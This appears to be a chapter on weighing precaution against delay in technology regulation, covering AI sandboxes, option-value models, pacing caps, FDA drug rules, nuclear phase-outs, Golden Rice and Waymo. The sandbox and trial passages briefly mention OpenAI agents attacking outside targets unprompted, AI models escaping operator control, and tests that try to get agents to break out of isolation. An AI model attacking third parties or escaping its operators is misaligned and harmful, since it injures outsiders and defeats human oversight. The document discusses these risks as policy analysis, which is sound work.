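Kaivanto compares the possible verdicts to traffic lights. If the expected loss from one error is far greater than from the other, hardly any test result would change the decision, so the regulator can give a red or green light without waiting for more science. When the expected losses are closer, the light is amber, which Kaivanto interprets as "wait and monitor". Strictly, though, under the basic formula the regulator should just act on the test result. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely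 to arrive soon enough to justify the delay.

Kaivanto also offers an explanation for polarisation. If someone doesn't trust the science at all, the test gives them no information, so their verdict depends only on their prior beliefs and how bad they think each error is. A small difference in these can then move a person from "allow everything" to "shut it down". This may describe part of the AI debate, although people can also trust the same evidence and disagree about the stakes.

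Even though the two weak principles are compatible, people who accept both can still reach opposite verdicts if they estimate the costs differently. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over every number, but these disputes would be about the estimates instead of about which principle to follow.

### What this implies for regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision, usually for a limited time and with a limited number of users. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and its medicines regulator started another in 2024 for medical devices that use AI. In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox works by keeping the possible harm small, so that the regulator can learn without expecting either error to cause an overwhelming loss. The company can also redesign the product if the tests go badly.

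EU law originally required every member state to have an AI sandbox by August 2026. According to the European Parliament, amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and allow the EU's AI Office to create an EU-wide sandbox. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the changes are now law.

Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular uses of AI but not the general-purpose models behind them. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a program that reads X-rays, but not everything that millions of people, some of them criminals, might do with a frontier model. Without such a list, nobody can fully estimate how bad either error would be.

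This seems right about using a sandbox to certify that a frontier model is safe for every purpose. Supervised testing can still reveal particular dangers, and one serious danger may be enough to justify blocking a release. But the harm also has to stay inside the sandbox, and developers can't take this for granted, since OpenAI agents have attacked outside targets without being instructed to. If a model might escape, H should include the damage it could do outside, and the test itself may need to be blocked.

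### Extinction, disputed probabilities and unequal harms

As H grows, the approval threshold falls towards zero. For someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad, any chance of it rules out approval. But blocking AI might also leave some chance of extinction, and we can't use the formula to compare two infinite losses. We can still ask which policy makes extinction less likely.

If extinction is very bad but not infinitely so, they can ask how much a restriction reduces the risk. For example, a delay that cost 8 million lives would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing 8 billion people by more than 0.1 percentage points. Including future generations would make the required reduction smaller. Both sides of this comparison are deaths, so if people count them all as losses, loss aversion makes no difference. (These are not estimates for AI, which come in "Estimating what a delay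 to advanced AI would cost".)

When people dispute p, the probability of harm, it helps to calculate the threshold first. If the threshold is 10% and credible estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, everyone should approve despite the dispute. If the estimates run from 1% to 30%, the formula doesn't settle the decision, and the useful evidence is whatever would move people across the 10% line. The calculation also makes clear what each side must believe. Someone who thinks the harm would be 99 times the benefit and still wants approval must believe that the chance of harm is below 1%, and should be able to explain why. If people also dispute H, or suspect harms nobody has thought of, they can repeat the calculation with a larger H and see whether the decision changes.

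The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of giving a company and its customers 1 unit of benefit, and a 5% chance of doing 9 units of harm to the neighbours instead. The expected total is a gain of 0.5, but the neighbours have an expected loss of 0.45 and no chance of gaining anything. They would be right to object even though the technology passes the test, and it would be a mistake to accuse them of loss aversion.

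Under Fuller's idea of compensation, the company would have to pay for the damage. It and its customers would still expect to gain 0.5, so they should be willing to go ahead on those terms. A company that wants approval but refuses liability may be relying on other people to bear the risk. Compensation only works if the victims survive and the company can pay, so it can't make an extinction risk acceptable. A restriction can also be objectionable because it treats people unequally. Patients who miss a treatment because of a needless delay may bear most of the harm, while the people the delay protects were never in much danger.

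## Checking whether waiting buys knowledge or safety

Regulators can usually postpone a decision about a technology instead of approving it today or blocking it forever. Waiting makes sense if they will know more later or if someone will have made the technology safer by then. A person who merely prefers the present will want to wait even if neither is likely, so asking what a delay would achieve is a good way to look for status quo bias.

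### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a piece of wilderness and preserving it. If people don't yet know how valuable the land is as wilderness but expect to find out, preserving it lets them build later if it turns out to be worth little, whereas they can't restore it if they build and then learn it was valuable. The prospect of learning therefore adds to the value of preserving the land for now. Economists call this added value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

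*Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) makes a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often simplify such decisions by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry proved that this leads them to take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk neutral. Option value is therefore distinct from loss aversion and risk aversion, and it sometimes justifies waiting even for someone who has neither.

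### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields 2 units of benefit in each of two periods if it is harmless, and causes a single irreversible loss of 10 units if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is 20%. Approving it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units.

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit. If the regulator learns by the second period whether the technology is harmless, they will approve it only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If they learn nothing, approving it in the second period would be worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so they will block it and get 0. With a chance q of learning the truth, waiting is worth 1.6q, which is more than the 1.2 from approving now only if q is above 75%. A regulator who thinks researchers have a 60% chance of finding the answer should therefore approve the technology now.

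People can easily overstate the benefit of waiting by ignoring the value of approval. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning to someone who will wait anyway from the net value of waiting. If the regulator is certain to learn the truth, the value of learning is 1.6, but the net value of waiting is 0.4.

The chance of learning needed to justify waiting falls quickly as the possible loss grows. If the loss is 12, waiting is better than approving now when q is above 50%. If the loss is 16 or more, approving now is worth zero or less, so any chance of learning makes waiting better. People who fear a catastrophe from AI therefore don't have to show that a delay would probably settle the question. But if nobody could learn anything from a delay, asking for one amounts to asking for a ban.

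Irreversibility matters just as much. Suppose instead that a harmful technology did 5 units of damage per period, and the regulator could recognise the harm and withdraw it after the first period. Approving now would be worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2, which beats waiting even if waiting is certain to reveal whether the technology is harmful.

Evidence that falls short of certainty is useful only if it could change the decision. In the original example, approval in the second period is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 17%. A study that could only lower the estimate from 20% to 18% would be useless to this regulator, even if scientists found it interesting.

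Waiting can also improve safety without answering the original question. If engineers spent the first period improving the technology and cut the chance of harm from 20% to 5%, approving it in the second period would be worth 1.4, which is more than 1.2. The delay would be worthwhile only if they cut the chance below about 6.7%.

### When expected learning favours less caution

Expecting to know more soon can also be a reason to be less careful today. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) considered a substance that people enjoy now but that may build up and harm them later, as carbon dioxide does. They asked which of two societies should use less of it now if both face the same risk today, but scientists in only one will learn more about the damage before the next period.

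The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on how much people use now. They will be able to adjust their later use to the true danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back today. But because they will respond strongly to whatever they learn, their future is also more variable, and they may want to prepare for that by using less now.

Which effect is larger depends on how welfare v rises with consumption c. Risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how much people want to save when their future becomes more uncertain. Gollier and colleagues proved that expecting to learn more later justifies more caution today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

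In the formula economists use most often, the value of an extra unit of consumption is c^−γ, where c is consumption and a higher γ means more aversion to risk. Risk aversion is then γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. When γ is exactly 1, expected learning doesn't change how much of the substance people should use now, and when γ is higher, they should use more. Published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so nobody can assume it is below 1.

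Irreversibility still pushes towards caution in this model. In one simulation, with γ at 0.5, better information cut the best level of early use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove what had already built up. But with γ above 1, better information and irreversibility push in opposite directions, so the overall result is unclear.

This does not refute Arrow and Fisher, who considered risk-neutral decisions in which acting now mainly removes later options. Releasing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) resembles building on wilderness, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Deciding how heavily schools should rely on AI tutors is probably more like deciding how much of the substance to use. In such cases, someone who argues for caution because evidence is coming has to explain why that is a reason to hold back now instead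 of adjusting later.

All these calculations start from a known probability of harm. Henry and Henry (2026), in *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle*, dropped that assumption. For example, a country that burns coal for all its electricity could switch to gas, whose expected benefit scientists can calculate, or pay for research into a carbon-free method, whose expected benefit they can't. A planner who considers only options with well-established odds will ignore the research, and Henry and Henry show that this can be a mistake. As they admit, the general theorem is nearly trivial, because ruling out options in advance can't improve a decision. But the example shows that precaution can mean paying for research. They left irreversibility and learning over time for later work, so a regulator can't use their model to decide how long to wait.

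### Restrictions can be irreversible too

Deaths during a delay are permanent, even if the technology turns out to be safe. In the two-period example, this loss is already part of the benefit the regulator gives up by waiting, so it should not be counted again as a separate objection. But "choose the reversible option" is poor advice when both options do permanent damage.

Expertise can also disappear if a pause lasts long enough. Engineers find other work, teams break up, and lifting the restriction does not bring them back. The same is true of safety researchers who need new models to study. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by the economist Charles Kolstad in which a society pays for pollution controls, learns that the pollution was harmless, and can't quickly get its money back. In that model, the prospect of learning favoured less precaution at the start.

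A rule can also outlast its reason, because companies that already comply may want it kept as a barrier to new rivals, and officials may see no benefit in removing it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a one-period wait turns into a permanent ban. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 1.6q, and the chance of learning the truth has to exceed 83%, instead of 75%, for waiting to be the better choice. If the chance of a permanent ban is above 25%, waiting is the worse choice even when the regulator is certain to learn the truth. Moratoria do sometimes end, as several in "Cases in which caution was right, came late or was lifted in time" did, so this chance should be estimated, not assumed to be 100%.

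### Learning by waiting or by use

The example assumes that a regulator can learn about a technology without anyone using it. Economists who model AI disagree about whether this is true, so they give different advice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for instance, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the industries where it would do the least damage.

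In the paper's illustration, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The old technology grows at 2% a year. If the new one grows at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters little when the eventual benefits are so large.

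These figures depend on how fast people learn. If a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, two decades without one lower the chance of disaster only from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast whether one industry uses the technology or all do. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but acknowledge that early use might speed up learning.

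Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is more likely to be discovered the more people use AI. The table shows how expected learning affects early adoption, compared with a case where nobody can learn anything. An optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even without learning more, and a pessimist someone who would not.

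| How people learn | If they can give the technology up | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Surprisingly, the chance to learn from use can justify approval even for a pessimistic regulator. In the version of the two-period example where the harm is 5 per period, a regulator who can't learn anything should approve the technology only if the chance of harm is below 29%. If a period of use reveals whether the technology is harmful and the regulator can then withdraw it, the limit rises to 44%. A regulator who puts the chance at 35% should therefore approve it for that information.

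A small trial can combine the advantages of both approaches. In the example with the irreversible loss of 10, suppose the regulator can learn the truth by letting a tenth of the users try the technology. If both the benefit and the harm are a tenth of their full size during the trial, the plan is worth 1.56, almost as much as learning the truth without any use. But if a harmful technology can cause the whole loss of 10 during the trial, the plan is worth −0.24. The second assumption is more realistic for an AI system that might escape its operators' control, since a single copy could cause the whole loss.

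Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a technology behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside, as medicines roughly do, and badly when its effects depend on how people respond. A test might show that a chatbot makes cheating easier, but not how teachers and students will adapt over several years.

For frontier AI, this check should treat building a model separately from releasing it, because developers learn different things from each. Developers who train a new model and keep it isolated can study its abilities and whether it obeys instructions, but not what millions of users will do with it. Restricting release therefore leaves much of the safety research intact, while halting training limits researchers to existing models. Amodei thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough to be worth studying in this way, but some faults might appear only in their successors.

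Companies usually learn about a model before regulators do, and may have reasons to keep quiet. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that private laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so the laboratories have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. They recommend a quota that limits how far a firm can develop the technology but leaves it free to respond to what it learns below that limit.

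*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a later model in which people can learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. The regulator caps how much a firm can scale up the technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The paper proves that this policy gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever else the firm knows and however much more it likes risk than society does. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The result still holds if time allows people to fix the technology as well as study it. *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) similarly concludes that caps on early actions can help when decision-makers hold biased beliefs.

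This kind of speed limit is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a pause, though the right cap could be zero growth for some period. We can't determine the right cap from the theorem alone, because the cap depends on the regulator's own estimates of harm and benefit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assess a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. With hindsight they think this "seems premature", because stronger systems have done no significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The learning is good evidence against the letter, but the lack of harm is weaker evidence, since an unwise gamble can still turn out well. They also wrote this in June 2026, and by September Amodei was citing attacks by OpenAI's agents as a reason to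 slow down.

### What a proposal to wait should specify

A proposal to wait should specify what people will learn or fix, who will do it, and by when. "Pause until we understand AI" specifies none of these. A better proposal might have companies release no agent more capable than today's for nine months, while an independent institute tries to get unreleased agents to break out of isolated computers. If none succeeds in an agreed number of attempts, the restriction ends. Critics can argue about whether nine months is enough and whether the attempts would reveal the danger.

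Naming who will do the safety research matters because a pause does not guarantee that anyone will do it. The institute in this example would need money, staff and access to the models. If the plan is for governments to write rules during the delay, its supporters should explain why governments could finish in time. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate, even compared with earlier technologies.

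A deadline makes it possible to notice that a delay is failing. If researchers learn nothing in the first year, that should lower everyone's estimate of what they will learn in the second, unless something specific went wrong and someone has corrected it. A supporter who asks for another year regardless may just be attached to the present. Reviewing the danger itself at the deadline is also wise. Godard (2026), in *On the Precautionary Principle*, recalls a warning from the French debate that the earlier people consider a hazard, the more severe it seems to them and the stricter the prevention they want. (Bostrom's models of how long to wait for safer AI come in "Estimating what a delay to advanced AI would cost".)

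One can also ask supporters whether they would want the delay even if nobody would learn or fix anything during it. If they would, option value is not their reason. They might still be right if the possible loss is large enough to justify blocking the technology, but then they should defend a ban rather than a delay.

People who want to release a model and learn from its use should give the same details, including the harms that use would reveal, who would watch for them, and how quickly the company could withdraw the model. If the model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it, so learning that it is dangerous will come too late to prevent its use.

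## Cases in which safety rules slowed beneficial technology

Safety rules have sometimes kept people from using technologies that would have saved lives. Economists have estimated the losses from several of these rules. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a rule, so each estimate combines records, such as the number of new drugs or the amount of coal a country burned, with a model of that alternative. The records are mostly reliable, and most of the disagreements are about the models.

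### Medicines

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if it had shown that the drug was safe and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set time. That year, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress also required evidence that new drugs worked and made companies wait for the FDA's approval.

In the early 1970s the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the law had cost patients. According to Econlib, an online economics library, he found that companies introduced an average of 43 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after it. He used the earlier relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He valued the missing drugs by looking at how much of the new drugs patients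 had been buying, and at what prices. By his estimate, the law stopped people from wasting money on useless drugs, but the loss from missing good ones was much larger, and the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on prescription drugs.

The number of new drugs did fall, though the size of the fall depends on the years compared. According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, it went from 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70. It is less clear that the 1962 law caused the fall. The number had started to drop before then, possibly because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. British companies, which worked under looser rules, also got fewer new drugs from their research in the 1960s, although the decline was steeper in the United States.

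The value Peltzman put on the lost drugs is even more doubtful. Spending on a drug shows its worth only if patients and their doctors can tell whether it works. When the FDA reviewed drugs it had approved before 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, and people had been buying many of them for years. Peltzman's estimate is probably too high. Still, according to the Cato article, developing a drug took a couple of years in the early 1960s and most of a decade by 1976. The law must account for some of that increase, and some of the delayed drugs were good.

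A later reform makes it easier to estimate the harm from delay alone. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drug applications, on condition that the agency hired more reviewers and met deadlines. The standard of proof stayed the same, so the main change was speed. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years.

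The life-years are "equivalent" because Philipson and colleagues calculated them from money rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They estimated that patients and companies gained between $18 billion and $31 billion from earlier sales, then converted that sum into life-years at $100,000 each. The faster reviews are documented, but the life-years depend on a model of what drugs are worth to the people who buy them. The estimate is therefore open to the same objection as Peltzman's, though less so, since these drugs had at least passed trials.

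Philipson and colleagues calculated an extreme upper bound of about 56,000 life-years lost to faster review. They attributed to faster review all the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and they assumed that those drugs had helped no one. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, but even the lowest estimate of the gain is more than three times as large.

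However, the bound covers only withdrawn drugs, so it omits harm from dangerous side effects that a slower review would have uncovered in drugs still on sale. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. This is a reason to doubt the size of the net gain, but the uncounted harm would have to be more than twice the upper bound to turn that gain into a loss.

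The agency also has to decide how convincing a trial must be. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A lower threshold lets fewer useless drugs through, but for a trial of a given size it also rejects more good ones. The expected harm is

(1 − e)αS + eβD,

where e is the chance that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, β is the chance that a good drug fails, S is the harm from giving people a useless drug with side effects, and D is the harm from leaving the disease untreated.

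Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a trial at the usual threshold would detect a good drug 80% of the time. A threshold of 2.5% then minimises the expected harm only if approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a good one. If rejecting a good one is ten times as bad, the best threshold is about 28%. (These numbers are an illustration.)

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving an ineffective treatment against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated that the best significance threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, was 27.9%, compared with the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which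 is less deadly, they found that 2.5% was too lenient. The method can also weigh the harms by patients' own preferences, which gave a threshold of 3.2%, close to the convention, for a hypothetical trial of a heart failure device.

It follows from the arithmetic that a single fixed threshold can be too strict for one disease and too lax for another. The figure of 27.9% is much less certain, because it comes entirely from a model and no regulator has tried it. The calculation also leaves out how companies might respond. More than one in four useless drugs would pass a trial at that threshold, so companies might test more drugs that they don't expect to work, and patients who took those drugs could miss the chance to join a trial of something better.

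The evidence about drug rules is fairly thin considering how many people the rules affect. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* points out that the evidence for the FDA's own policies falls short of what the FDA requires to approve a drug.

### Nuclear power

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan stopped running all its nuclear plants. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised their prices, especially in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity and that more people died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied. The evacuation after the accident had caused about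 1,232 deaths, and nobody had yet died of radiation. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

The price increases are documented, but the link between prices and deaths is a statistical estimate from regional differences. The comparison with the accident is less certain, because the two figures are so close that a small error could reverse their order. However, the cities contained only 28% of Japan's population, so the national toll was presumably higher. The abstract of Neidell and colleagues' revised version keeps the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison.

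The comparison is also flawed because the remaining plants were shut down to prevent another accident, so the extra deaths should be compared with the deaths in future accidents that the shutdown prevented. Shortly after Fukushima, Japanese officials had good reason to think they had underestimated earthquakes and tsunamis. A few months of inspections would have been easy to defend, but keeping nearly every plant closed for years is harder to justify.

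Germany's decision is easier to assess because German reactors face no tsunamis. In 2011 the government closed almost half of the country's nuclear plants and set 2022 as the deadline for the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records to train a model that predicts which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

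Most of this cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution. In an earlier version, Jarvis and colleagues estimated 1,100 such deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion a year.

| Effect of the phase-out | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | $8.7 billion |
| Climate damage | $1.8 billion |
| Running dearer power plants and importing electricity | $1.6 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
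| Less nuclear waste and accident risk | −$0.2 billion |

The first row is based on a value of $7.9 million per life. At $3 million, one of the lowest values for Germany, the total falls to $6.4 billion. Multiplying the estimated risk from accidents and waste by ten raises the benefit of the phase-out to only $2 billion.

Jarvis and colleagues also asked how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. If the plants would otherwise have closed ten years later, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years, at $12 billion a year. The highest estimate for the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, so the phase-out would have been worthwhile if it eliminated a one in three chance of an accident on that scale. With the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost in the published version, the break-even chance is still roughly 10%.

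The actual chance seems to have been far lower. By one fairly pessimistic estimate, the world's reactors have a 50% chance of producing an accident as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of them. Even at the pessimistic end of that range, this implies about a 1% chance over the 21 years.

The energy researcher Mark Delucchi criticised the study's question as too narrow. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, he says everyone already knew that coal probably does more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. His point about energy policy is fair, but it doesn't undermine the estimate of how closing working plants early affected people's health.

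Between 2011 and 2017, Germany built more than enough wind, solar and hydroelectric power to replace the reactors it closed. Supporters of the phase-out can also cite this in its defense, but the new power could have replaced coal instead. Grist reports that if Germany had built the same renewables and kept its reactors, it would have burned a third less coal for electricity. The supporters' argument is stronger if the phase-out caused some of the building. In a scenario where it did, Jarvis and colleagues found that the cost of the phase-out fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year.

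Other estimates of the deaths vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later preprint, gives a total of 5,800 avoidable deaths. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000, but it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced much of it. Individual deaths can't be traced to coal plants, so all of these numbers depend on general estimates of how pollution affects health. We can be fairly confident that the phase-out killed more people than it saved, but we don't know how many more.

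Safety rules can also block nuclear power by making new plants too expensive. The cost of American plants more than doubled each time the country doubled the total capacity it had built, and critics often blame regulators. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the cost increase for one standard design between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. A government database from the time lists many causes for these expenses, including safety rules that kept changing during construction.

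To measure the effect of the rules more directly, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction work. About another 30% came from redesigning the building, and most of the rest came from other declines in productivity. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because another crew was in the way.

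The 30% is not a reliable estimate of the share of nuclear power's rising costs that regulation caused, because the direct cost of the containment building is only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and assigning each slowdown to a cause took judgment. The figure could also understate what safety cost, because the redesign made it possible to cool the reactor in an emergency without operators. Estimating deaths would also require knowing how many more plants companies would have built at a lower price and what those plants would have replaced.

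### Golden Rice and gene-edited plants

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. It is meant to treat vitamin A deficiency, which blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, more than half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and hoped to give farmers the first varieties by 2002. Most countries require special safety approval for genetically modified crops but not for ordinary ones, even though ordinary breeding also changes genes in unpredictable ways.

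Wesseler and Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million healthy life-years in India. They combined an earlier study's estimate of the harm vitamin A deficiency does there with a pessimistic forecast of how much of that harm the rice would prevent. The estimate comes from a model because nobody in India was eating Golden Rice.

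They then asked how much harm the Indian government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Let V be the value of approving the rice if the feared harm is imaginary, q the chance that it is imaginary, h the yearly rate at which the truth might come out, and μ the discount rate (how much less a benefit is worth if it comes a year later). Waiting is worth qVh/(μ + h), because the government approves the rice only if the fear proves false, and does so late. Approving now is worth V − G, where G is the feared harm. Waiting is therefore better only if

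G > V × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h).

They put V at $2.76 billion, after subtracting the cost of a publicity campaign and of maintaining the new varieties. With q at 50%, h at 0.1 (an average wait of ten years) and μ at about 3%, G must be at least $1.7 billion. The formula counts the whole feared harm against immediate approval, even though there is a 50% chance that the harm is imaginary. If the government instead counted half of it, G would have to be at least $3.4 billion. Both figures far exceed the roughly $20 million needed to introduce the rice. But these figures are what a government weighing costs and benefits this way would have to believe, not a measurement of what Indian officials believed.

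The strongest objection is that regulators may not have caused the delay. *Disembedding Grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) argues that breeders had not yet produced a variety that farmers would want to plant. The International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the rice, acknowledged in 2014 that it yielded less in field trials than popular local varieties. If the rice was not ready, India could not have lost ten years of benefits from it. *Golden rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman's reply to their critics, maintains that misguided regulation caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years. Regulation and breeding problems probably both contributed to the delay, since strict rules on field trials also slow breeding. But the published estimate attributes the whole delay to approval, so it is too high to the extent that breeding was behind schedule.

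Greenpeace objected in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A, which assumed that the child got none from anything else. Breeders raised the beta-carotene from 1.6 micrograms per gram of rice in early versions to as much as 35. In a trial with Chinese children, half a cup a day supplied about 60% of the recommended vitamin A. The journal later retracted the paper because the researchers could not show proper ethical approval, but it did not accuse them of inventing the results.

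In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice. Greenpeace and other groups sued, and in April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permit on precautionary grounds, because scientists still disagreed about whether the rice was safe. The ruling comes close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, because the court did not have to compare the risk of eating the rice with the risk of vitamin A deficiency.

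The European Union has started to loosen its rules for gene-edited plants. Gene editing lets scientists alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the law on genetically modified organisms also covers these plants. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of edits that ordinary breeding could also have produced. The exemption would not cover plants that tolerate weedkillers. It would also exclude Golden Rice, because that plant contains genes from maize and a bacterium. How scientists made a plant is at best a rough guide to its risk, so the exemption may still leave out some harmless plants.

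### Self-driving cars

People tend to demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled how many American deaths this demand might cause. They compared allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They varied their assumptions about how fast people would buy the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Under every combination they tried, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the long run, in some cases more than half a million.

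Kalra and Groves relied entirely on modelling, since there were hardly any driverless cars to observe in 2017. Cars that are 10% safer save few lives at first. If they drove a tenth of all miles in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths. Most of the lives saved in the model come later, because the cars keep improving and an early start puts more of them on the road by the time they are much safer. An early start could instead delay those benefits if a horrifying crash turned the public against the technology. Kalra and Groves mentioned this risk, but it is hard to model.

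We now have direct evidence that some of these cars are safe. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis counts real crashes, although the human figure requires some modelling to match the places where Waymo drives. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to have only about three in that distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

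An 82% reduction exceeds the 75% mark in Kalra and Groves's comparison. A regulator who kept such cars off city streets until they were nearly perfect would be making the mistake Kalra and Groves warned about. California hasn't done that, and Waymo's cars were still running on its city streets in mid-November 2026, when the company was providing more than half a million rides a week nationwide.

On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Carscoops (2026) reported at the end of the month, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

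The crash figures don't settle whether the ban keeps a safer technology off the road, as opponents of regulation could claim. Most of Waymo's miles were on city streets, where a car that can't interpret the road ahead can usually stop. Stopping on a freeway is dangerous, and so is driving towards a road crew. Unlike one human driver's misreading of a closure, a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it. The ban is also narrow and easy to lift, and Waymo's own pause suggests that the company took the problem seriously too.

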